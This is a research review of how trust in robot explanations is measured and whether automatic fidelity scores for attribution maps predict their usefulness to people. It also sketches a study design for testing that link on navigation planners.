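In 2000, Jian and colleagues published a widely used scale for trust in automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, some expressing distrust ("I am wary of the system") and others trust ("The system is reliable"). A nurse may find a robot reliable and still watch it closely near patients, but an average over both kinds of statement doesn't show this combination. One statement is about being familiar with the system, so the score can rise just because people have seen the robot more often. Others mention deception and integrity, which are hard to judge in a path planner.

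Schaefer wrote the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) for robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable or malfunction. The full version has 40 items and a short version has 14. Percentages are useful because a tester can compare them with the robot's actual record. But three of the 14 items in the short version are about giving information, giving feedback and communicating with people, which is a problem in a study of explanations. If a silent robot starts to talk and these three answers go from 0 to 100 per cent, the average rises by 21 points, even if the robot drives no better.

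A single trust rating is quick enough to repeat during a task. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) collected ratings with a slider and did not define trust for participants. When participants were asked afterwards what had changed their trust, 85 per cent of responses mentioned the robot's accuracy or where it stowed things. But one person was unsure what trust meant, and another had moved the slider to see whether it affected the robot.

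When trust is measured also matters. Robinette found that trust fell significantly after a guide robot failed once. In Hunt (2025), *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained it. A single questionnaire right after the refusal would have missed this benefit.

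A questionnaire also has to specify what people are rating their trust in. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) measured whether users trusted the explanations of a route to be correct, which is different from trusting the route itself. For example, a person who believes an explanation showing that the planner ignores glass doors should trust the planner less.

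### Twenty plans, six of them unsafe

Suppose a user accepts or rejects 20 plans, 14 safe and six unsafe. The table compares the user's decisions without an explanation and with two hypothetical explanations, one that only reassures the user and one that helps the user spot unsafe plans.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plans accepted (of 14) | 12 | 14 | 14 |
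| Unsafe plans accepted (of 6) | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All plans accepted | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% | 90% |

The reassuring explanation raises acceptance from 80 to 100 per cent, but the share of correct decisions stays at 70 per cent, because the user now accepts two safe plans they used to reject and two unsafe plans they used to catch. In a study that measured only reliance, this explanation would look like a success. The revealing explanation leaves acceptance at 80 per cent, so the same study would find no effect, although the user makes four fewer mistakes.

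The share of correct decisions is not enough either, because it depends on how many of the plans are safe. If 19 of the 20 plans were safe, a user who accepted everything would be right 95 per cent of the time. It is better to report the two acceptance rates separately:

$$H=\frac{\text{safe plans accepted}}{\text{all safe plans}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{unsafe plans accepted}}{\text{all unsafe plans}} .$$

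The difference $H-F$ measures discrimination, which is how well the user tells safe plans from unsafe ones. Without an explanation, $H$ is 0.86 and $F$ is 0.67, so discrimination is 0.19. Discrimination falls to zero with the reassuring explanation, because both rates are 1, and rises to 0.67 with the revealing explanation.

Psychologists often use another measure of discrimination, $d'=z(H)-z(F)$, where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Without an explanation, $d'$ is 0.64, but with the reassuring explanation it is undefined because $z(1)$ is infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of accepted plans and 1 to the total number of plans, separately for safe and unsafe plans. This gives the reassuring explanation a $d'$ of 0.37, although the user accepts every plan and therefore shows no discrimination. The error comes from the unequal numbers of safe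 and unsafe plans, so researchers should also publish the raw counts.

Whether more acceptance is a good result depends on what the mistakes cost. Let $c_s$ be the cost of rejecting a safe plan and $c_u$ the cost of accepting an unsafe one. The reassuring explanation changes the total cost by

$$2c_u-2c_s ,$$

so it helps only if rejecting a safe plan costs more than accepting an unsafe one. That may be true if "unsafe" means brushing against a curtain and a rejected plan delays a patient's medicine. It is not true if the robot could hit someone.

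### Watching what people do

*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as reliance or compliance. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, did this with 60 people. Participants played the video game Snake while supervising a small robot driving across a large grid map. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as squares showing comets on a map of space. The more attention they gave to the game, the more they were relying on the robot.

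Half of the participants received a one-sentence explanation that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets". Each person watched three runs, and in two of them the robot entered a forbidden square. During the first two runs, people with the explanation concentrated more on their game. By the third run, the effect was no longer significant. The questionnaires did not detect these changes, or even a difference in trust between runs with and without errors. This may be because people without the explanation did not know that entering a comet square was an error.

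Rosenthal and Carter conclude that explanations can help people get used to a new robot. The result is less encouraging for trust calibration, since people paid less attention to a robot that broke the explanation's rule in two of its three runs. But they did not take longer to report errors, so the extra reliance may have done no harm in this task.

Wang and colleagues measured stated trust and compliance separately in an online simulation with 160 people. A robot scouted buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous, and its human teammate decided whether to put on protective gear before entering. Putting on the gear took about 30 seconds, while entering a dangerous building without it meant restarting the mission. One version of the robot was always right, and another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some versions also gave their confidence in each assessment or listed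 what each sensor had detected.

They report that explanations improved trust and team performance. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a later experiment with the same kind of mission, in which the faulty robot was right 80 per cent of the time. With that robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions.

These explanations could help because they contained evidence of the robot's mistakes. When the faulty camera disagreed with the other sensors, the robot reported lower confidence, so people could see which assessments to doubt. TIAGo's coloured maps include no such warning. If someone set the robot's width too small in both the global and local planners, the robot could head straight for a gap it can't fit through. The local plan would still follow the global plan, so the deviation map would show hardly any colour. A visitor could easily take that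 as a sign that all is well.

### Medicine bottles and a rating from 0 to 100

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of which robot explanations increase trust. In the study, a robot arm opened medicine bottles, some with safety locks. One component planned a sequence of actions such as pushing and twisting, another chose the next action based on the forces on the gripper, and a combined system used both.

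In the experiment, 150 people in five groups watched one successful and one failed attempt to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other groups also saw the planned actions, the forces, both, or a written summary at the end. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then predicted the robot's next actions in new videos that had no explanation. The table compares each explanation with no explanation.

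| Explanation | Stated trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned actions | higher (p = .027) | higher (p = .004) |
| Forces | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Both | higher (p = .019) | higher (p = .002) |
| Written summary | no clear difference | higher (p = .036) |

Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the components that gain the most trust are not necessarily those that matter most for the task. This claim is well supported only for the hardest bottle, which the robot had to pinch open. On that bottle, the force component did better than the action planner, but showing the forces did not clearly raise trust. Over all five bottles, the two components had similar success rates (p = .72). The combined system opened the most bottles, and its display received the highest trust ratings.

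The trust results are also less certain than the prediction results. If we apply a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairwise comparisons among the five groups, the two strongest differences in prediction remain significant, but none of the differences in trust do.

All five groups watched the same robot, so a higher rating doesn't mean people judged its ability more accurately. Edmonds and colleagues treated correct predictions as a second measure of trust, but a person can correctly predict that a robot will fail. The two measures should stay separate. For example, the written summary improved predictions without clearly raising trust.

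### Three studies of explanations in words

More recent studies have mostly tested spoken or written explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about coloured maps. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) showed 30 students and staff a mobile robot that described what it saw, speaking its explanations and displaying them over a heat map of the camera image. They report that trust rose by 16.7 percentage points, understanding by 23.3 points, and preference from 50 to 76.7 per cent, but they report no statistical test for these changes.

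The reported preference score of 76.7 per cent also does not match the counts. Each neutral answer counts as half a vote, so 22 people in favour and six neutral out of 30 should give 83.3 per cent. In the survey, 66.7 per cent agreed that the explanations increased their trust and 73.3 per cent that they helped them understand the robot's decisions. The reported gains in trust and understanding are exactly these shares minus 50, which suggests that the baseline was an assumed midpoint and not a measurement without explanations. With 30 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trust figure is about 49 to 81 per cent, which includes 50. The trust question ("The robot's explanations increased my trust in it") is also worded in a way that encourages agreement.

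A language model, not the planner, produced the explanations. It received a caption of the camera image and a summary of the heat map, which came from a separate image-recognition network. Its instructions were to end with a "random suitable rerouting phrase". The text took about 20 seconds on average to appear, while an autonomous run with explanations lasted about 23 seconds. Any increase in trust therefore can't have come from accurate information about how the robot chose its path.

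The study therefore resembles a test of placebo explanations, except that it had no group with real explanations for comparison. A trust study with coloured maps could again include a group that sees pictures made for other rooms. If those pictures raised trust as much as the correct ones, people would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The study should also include some unsafe plans for participants to accept or reject, because a misleading map does the most harm if it makes people accept those.

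Young and colleagues found that trust correlated strongly with satisfaction with the explanations (r = 0.949) among the 12 people who followed their robot guide dog. Some of their 14 trust items, which they adapted from Schaefer's scale, concern communication, so the trust and satisfaction questionnaires partly measure the same thing. People who tend to give high ratings will also do so on both. A more informative analysis would check whether a person's trust rises when their satisfaction rises from one version of the explanations to another.

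The robot guide dog always gave some explanation during the rated trials, so the study can't show whether explanations increase trust. Trust ratings were higher when it spoke every three seconds than when it spoke every two (3.81 against 3.49 out of 5), but the difference was not significant after correction (p = .063). More worryingly, both blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite way of speaking made it more trustworthy, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". But the system sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and it failed to detect walls and support beams that some participants bumped into.

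*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured trust separately from people's ability to judge plans. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from a classical planner, which was always correct, and two from a language model, which was correct half the time. They rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Planner | Correct judgements (of 2) | Trust after feedback, explanation or revision |
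|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | no significant difference from 3.85 |
| Language model, plan revised with the user | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgements of the language model's plans (p = .020) but did not significantly improve their trust. But each explanation told people whether the plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it, so anyone who believed the explanations would have been right every time. The improvement therefore does not show that people understood the planner better. Even with this help, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

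Average trust did not change, and a rise would not have been justified because the planner was correct half the time with or without explanations. Average trust can also stay the same when people calibrate well, trusting the planner more after a correct plan and less after a wrong one. With the revised plans, people's trust was higher and their judgement worse than with the plain language model. Neither difference was statistically significant, but larger studies should look for the same pattern, because Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a plan too much after helping to revise it.

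### What a sample of 24 can rule out

De Heuvel and colleagues provide more direct evidence about visual explanations because they highlighted obstacles in virtual reality. They found no significant effect of highlighting on trust (F(1,23) = 1.62, p = .216), but they measured trust with only one question, the trust calibration item from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. This item measured whether people felt able to judge the robot rather than whether they could actually do so. Participants never had to decide whether to let the robot continue.

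The result leaves open whether highlighting affects trust. If the difference favoured highlighting, the F value corresponds to an average increase of 0.26 standard deviations of the individual changes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.68. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a moderate increase, no change or a small decrease would all be compatible with the result. A study of 24 people has about an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant result if the true effect is 0.6 standard deviations, but only about a 30 per cent chance if it is 0.3. Researchers would need about 90 people to detect the smaller effect 80 per cent of the time.

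These studies don't show that words increase trust while pictures fail to. Sotomi and colleagues did not establish an increase in trust, Young and colleagues had no trials without explanations for comparison, and Chen and colleagues found no significant change. In Edmonds and colleagues' experiment, the displays that seemed to raise trust were visual, but they showed planned actions rather than obstacles.

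### Comfort and safety

Some researchers value stated trust for its own sake. Chen and colleagues argue that without trust, even technically superior planners may struggle to gain acceptance. Comfort matters too, because a robot that frightens people in a hospital corridor does some harm even if it never touches anyone. Most bystanders have no button to accept or reject the robot's plan, so it makes sense to ask them how safe they feel and observe whether they step aside or keep walking.

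For safety, a feeling of trust is useful only if it leads people to rely on the robot when they should and to stop it otherwise. A blind person holding a guide robot's handle can be hurt by following an instruction that sounds confident but is wrong. In an evacuation, whether people follow a robot measures their reliance on it. Nayyar (2020) points out that stopping to listen to an explanation could delay people and put them at greater risk.

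Whether more trust is a good result depends on how safe the robot's plans are. If the robot drives safely but people are still nervous, an explanation that raises their stated trust can be beneficial. If the robot sometimes plans unsafe paths, the same rise in trust can make people less likely to intervene. A higher trust score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so studies should also report how often the robot's plans were unsafe and how many of those unsafe plans people accepted.

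## Do automatic scores predict whether an explanation helps people?

Researchers can compute a deletion area or an infidelity value from planner runs alone, but they need participants, often far more than the 24 in the virtual-reality study, to count how many unsafe plans people accept. If the automatic scores predicted which pictures help people, a laboratory could compare hundreds of pictures overnight and test only the best few with participants. We can't assume they do, because the visitor at the blocked doorway blamed the wall despite having a faithful picture.

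### Two measurements of the same picture

To test whether automatic scores predict how well explanations help people, researchers need an automatic score and a human result for the same pictures. The human result should be objective, such as the share of people who correctly predict the robot's next path. Researchers can then compare averages for each method, which gives one data point for LIME, one for Shapley values and so on, or compare individual pictures, which gives many more.

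An explanation's automatic score and people's accuracy can rise and fall together even if the explanation helps nobody, because both can depend on how hard the room is. Suppose the explanation of a room with one obstacle has an $R^2$ of 0.9, and 95 per cent of people who see it predict the robot's path correctly. In a cluttered room, the figures are 0.6 and 60 per cent. If people who saw the same rooms without the explanations also scored 95 and 60 per cent, $R^2$ only predicted how hard each room was. The human result should therefore be the gain in accuracy over people who saw the same room without the explanation.

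Answering this question requires a measure of fidelity and a separate test of whether explanations help people, and none of the studies of robots and driving planners described so far has both. Yang and colleagues measured fidelity without participants. de Heuvel and colleagues tested people but used the attribution scores as the answer key, so they had no separate measure of fidelity. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* presented each route with seven explanations, but its participants only rated their understanding and trust and chose the version they preferred.

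Halilović and Krivić proposed a study that would come closer to answering this question by altering explanations of a robot's path and testing how understandable they are. A keyword search of preprints for their user studies of altered path explanations found no results from it, and no other study that compares fidelity scores with human results for a robot planner, but one search is not enough to show that none exists. *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024), a later paper, models which explanations different users prefer. Halilovic's thesis summary also lists among its topics how an explanation's attributes affect understanding, satisfaction and trust.

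### Four studies of image classifiers

Researchers have tested the link between automatic scores and usefulness to people more directly on image classifiers. Four studies from 2021 found a weak link or none, but they used different scores and gave people different tasks.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some people also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for 150 correctly labelled photographs from each of two collections. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM maps of everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for all other combinations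 of method and collection.

All three scores measure localisation, meaning how well a map matches a box that people drew round the object. As Petsiuk and colleagues argued, a faithful map can fail that test, so the low correlations don't show that fidelity scores are useless. The study also collected only about two answers per map, which lowers any measured correlation. If the true share of people who judge a photograph correctly averages 80 per cent across photographs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32 with two answers per map and about 0.47 with 20.

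In one control, participants saw maps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object and has no access to the classifier. They judged 72.1 per cent of the photographs in the everyday collection correctly, compared with 72.6 per cent for people with GradCAM maps and 72.4 per cent for people without a map. These figures include photographs that the researchers had manipulated to fool the classifier. In this task, a map's connection to the classifier made almost no difference to accuracy. People who saw the three similar photographs did better, at 76.1 per cent.

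Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 950 people. In one task, people saw a classifier's answer with an explanation and rated how confident they were that the answer was right. With GradCAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct answers and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference of only 5.2 percentage points. The correlation between their confidence and the maps' localisation scores was close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship with localisation scores when people had to pick the correct answer from four explained options.

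Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the most relevant of the four studies, because they used the deletion score and tested whether people could predict the classifier. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks and analysed about 240 for each. Every participant saw one of six kinds of attribution map, no map, or a control map of eye-catching regions that did not depend on the classifier. In each of three sessions, they studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as

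$$\text{Utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who learned with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who learned without maps}},$$

combined over the three sessions. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
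| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. GradCAM maps helped people discover this and raised their average accuracy from 62 to 82 per cent. In the second task, people had to learn how a classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and several methods helped a little. In the third, the classifier often confused two species of fox, and no method helped.

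The deletion score had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness, and some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful in the first two tasks. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show people where to look but not what to look for. For example, a map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour matters. As evidence, they report that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, all the fox maps had high similarity scores, so this correlation may mostly reflect differences between three tasks.

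In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed 62 people photographs of happy and angry faces, starting with only the 5 per cent of pixels that an attribution method ranked highest and gradually adding more. People recognised the emotions best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. When the classifier received the same partial images, no method was clearly best.

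This result is weak evidence against fidelity scores. Participants had to recognise a face, not predict the classifier's output. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp outlines even when most of a network's weights are random, as Adebayo and colleagues showed, and outlines make faces easier to recognise. Participants also saw each of the ten faces with all three methods, so they could have remembered some answers. The paper's title says that the two kinds of measure "are not correlated", but the evidence is a comparison of how only three methods ranked on each.

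### Why the same kind of map helps in one study and not in another

Prior knowledge explains part of the disagreement. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a classifier that accepted or rejected its own labels by their confidence was right about 81 per cent of the time on unmanipulated everyday photographs. People who were shown attribution maps did 6 to 8 percentage points better. On dog breeds, which most participants did not know well, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. But knowing the animals did not help in the husky task, because Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

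Whether an explanation helps also depends on what people are asked. People can learn from a map that a classifier relies on snow without learning whether its answer for a particular photograph is right. Colin and colleagues asked people what the classifier would answer, while Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether its answer was correct.

The display can change the result too. When Kim and colleagues added class names to the HIVE display, people picked the correct answer slightly less often, possibly because the names made them prefer maps that outlined the named object. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and for hiding some of the values that the classifiers use to compare images. Kim and colleagues had simplified these displays because the full explanations overwhelmed people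 in pilot studies.

A map's deletion score is the same for experts and novices, whatever question they have to answer, so the score alone can't predict how much the map will help in every case. At best, it can predict this for a particular display, task and group of people.

### Chess pieces and Pac-Man

Removing a piece from a chessboard is much like removing an obstacle from a costmap, because the result is usually another valid input. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) removed pieces to explain moves by the chess program Stockfish. It introduced SARFA, one of the methods in the Atari benchmark, which scores a piece by its specific effect on the chosen move. Forty skilled players tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a saliency map.

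| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Based on changes across all moves | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Based on the chosen move's value | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Players solved more puzzles with no map than with maps from either of the two older methods, so bad maps seem to have hurt their performance. Puri and colleagues write that the maps in the last row were marginally better than none, which contradicts their own figure. SARFA also came first on an automatic score, which measured how well each map picked out the pieces that three expert players had marked as important in 100 puzzles.

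The two results agree, which is encouraging but proves little. With three methods, the same one would come first on two unrelated measures a third of the time by chance. The automatic score also measures plausibility, because experts, not Stockfish, supplied the answers. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move gives players a hint, so they can solve more puzzles without learning how Stockfish chooses its moves.

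*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested people's understanding of a system that acts over time. The study trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants watched short video summaries showing either typical moments or moments when the choice of action mattered a lot, with or without attribution maps. They named the objects that mattered most to each agent and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf.

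People who saw the important moments did significantly better on both tasks. Adding the maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that they helped people see what information the players relied on. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with a breakdown of the rewards the player expects. Huber and colleagues did not compare human results with a fidelity score, but their findings suggest that the choice of moments matters and that a score for single pictures would miss it.

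### Do the results carry over to obstacles on a map?

A costmap avoids some of the problems with photographs. The fox maps may have been useless because they showed where the important regions were but not what mattered about them. This is less of a problem in a costmap, because a room contains a few obstacles that people can name. An obstacle affects the path mostly by taking up space, so its location tells people much of what they need. Fidelity is also easier to measure, because a tester can run the planner on every combination of segments when there are no more than about ten.

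People already know a lot about paths. De Heuvel and colleagues' participants ranked the obstacles much better than chance even without highlighting. If 90 per cent of people predict a path correctly without a picture, even the most faithful picture can add only 10 percentage points, so fidelity will hardly correlate with the gain in such rooms. Pictures can help more where common sense fails, but people may also refuse to believe a picture that contradicts their intuition. I expect fidelity and the gain to be more closely linked in rooms where the robot's path is surprising, but this needs testing.

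The third difference is that a planner's explanations change over time. TIAGo's live display changes four times a second, and each picture can be faithful to its own plan while the sequence flickers too fast for anyone to follow. A fidelity score for one picture doesn't measure this. The image studies are a good reason to doubt that fidelity scores predict usefulness, but we can't infer from them how strong the link is for planners.

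### Can a language model take the participants' place?

Some newer work replaces the participants with a language model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark around Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources and makes tools. They trained three policies with different preferences, such as seeking diamonds or avoiding attacks on monsters. A system answers a question about one of these policies in words. The language model then reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the game's state and the action the policy should take after it. The benchmark makes each change, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions.

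A prediction counts as correct only if it matches what the policy does, so the evaluator can't reward an explanation just for sounding good. Explanations written by language models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for fluency in every category of question, but the best existing method averaged only 0.20 for faithfulness. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests the claims in a draft by changing the game's state and running the policy, reached 0.46. A version that reviewed and rewrote the draft without these tests reached 0.18.

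The comparison somewhat favours their method because it checks claims with the same kind of state change that the benchmark uses. Each explanation also has its own set of predictions, so the test may be easier for one with a few simple claims.

The evaluator's prior knowledge is a more serious problem. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, explanations that a language model produced without using the classifier scored 0.74, against 0.5 for guessing, and beat every method that did use it. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). An evaluator for a planner could likewise score well by assuming that robots take the nearest free doorway.

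The benchmark measures how well a language model can use an explanation. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people can predict the policies from the same explanations, and they say that such a study is necessary.

*AutoMetrics* (2025) builds automatic evaluators from about 80 human-labelled examples. Their results correlated with human ratings up to 33 per cent better than those of existing methods. But according to the paper, such evaluators can pick up quirks of the data, and experts still have to remove the misleading ones. An evaluator that predicts ratings would also be unsuitable if those ratings reflect a false sense of understanding, as the nurses' ratings in the care centre partly did.

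Before an evaluator replaces participants in a planner study, it should pass four tests:

1. It predicts how much each picture helps people in rooms, and with explanation methods, that its developers did not use to build it.
2. Without a picture, it does about as well as people do, and not better because it has read about robots.
3. Its accuracy changes as people's does when the colours are wrong.
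4. It makes people's mistakes, such as blaming the red wall in the blocked doorway. An evaluator that reads the legend perfectly would rate that picture as clear.

The fourth test is probably the hardest, because a better language model may make fewer of the mistakes the evaluation is meant to detect. Participants cost less than researchers often assume. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid 70 dollars for one HIVE study with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about 50 dollars.

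### How to run the missing study

The study could use TEB, whose paths are repeatable, and 48 pairs of rooms with four to ten obstacles in each room. For each pair, people first see one room with the robot's path and a coloured map. They then predict the path in the second room, without colours, where the planner's path depends on the same kind of feature. For example, if the first room shows that TEB avoids a gap between two tables, the second could have a similar gap between a cupboard and a wall. People relying on common sense alone should predict the right path in half of the second rooms and the wrong path in the rest.

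For each first room, the tester plans with every combination of obstacles and computes exact scores. The tester then deliberately makes less faithful versions of the picture. Swapping the colours of two obstacles works well because every version then contains the same colours and looks equally clear. Suppose there are four obstacles whose effects on the deviation add up. If all 16 possible removals are equally likely, swapping two scores that differ by $d$ gives an infidelity of $d^2/2$.

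| Version | Bin | Chair | Box | Wall | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Chair and box swapped | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.18 |
| Bin and chair swapped | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.62 |
| Bin and wall swapped | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.50 |

Three control groups show where any benefit comes from. The first sees the rooms and paths without colours. The second sees each obstacle in a colour that belongs to a different obstacle, which tests whether the colours' meaning matters. A completely random shuffle would not ensure this, because 15 of the 24 ways to arrange four colours leave at least one in place. The third sees obstacles coloured by their distance from the robot. These pictures look sensible but contain no information about the planner, like the eye-catching regions in the image studies.

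With 20 people in each of the seven groups, the study needs 140 participants. Each person should stay in one group, as in Colin and colleagues' study, because someone who has noticed a few wrong colours may stop trusting the correct ones. Everyone in the groups with pictures also has to see every picture. If they could choose, they would mostly ask about the rooms they found hard, which would distort the result. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) did offer a choice, which is a good way to find out when people want an explanation. People judged a robot's routes on 12 maps and could give up a few points to get one.

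The 140 people give 6,720 answers, but these are not independent. Some people are better at the task, and some rooms are easier. A mixed-effects model accounts for both. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ answers correctly for pair $j$, the model for the groups with coloured maps is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+(\beta_1+s_j)\,F_{ij}+u_i+v_j .$$

$F_{ij}$ is the fidelity of the picture the person saw, measured in standard deviations from the average for that room. The term $u_i$ is the person's ability, $v_j$ is how easy the pair is, and $s_j$ allows fidelity to matter more in some pairs than in others. The main result is $\beta_1$. If it is 0.5, a picture that is one standard deviation more faithful raises a typical person's chance of a correct answer from 60 to 71 per cent. A separate comparison with the group without colours tests whether the pictures help at all.

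Before collecting data, researchers should publish an analysis plan that specifies the fidelity score, what will replace removed obstacles, the main outcome and the rules for excluding participants. Otherwise they could try five fidelity scores on four outcomes and report the best result. Even if no score were related to any outcome, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

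A positive result would show that fidelity matters when it varies a lot. Pictures from LIME, Shapley values and region search probably differ much less in fidelity than the exact and swapped versions do. The study therefore needs a second stage in which researchers use the fitted model to predict how much real pictures will help in new rooms, then test those predictions with new participants.

### Five methods or 48 scenes

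It is tempting to take a shortcut and compare average scores for a handful of methods. The uncertainty of a correlation shows why this doesn't work. For a correlation $r$ between $n$ independent pairs of measurements, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Independent data points | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 |
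|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 48 | 0.25 to 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.5 across five methods is compatible with a strong positive relationship, none at all, or a fairly strong negative one. Colin and colleagues had six methods per task. With three methods, as in the studies of faces and chess puzzles, the formula for the confidence interval divides by zero. Adding participants makes each method's average more precise but doesn't solve this problem, which comes from having so few methods.

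With 48 scenes, the interval excludes zero, but the scenes have to be independent. Seven pictures of the same room or 48 frames from one drive don't count as separate scenes. Even 48 independent scenes are too few if the correlation is weak. A study would need about 194 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which is close to the highest that Nguyen and colleagues found.
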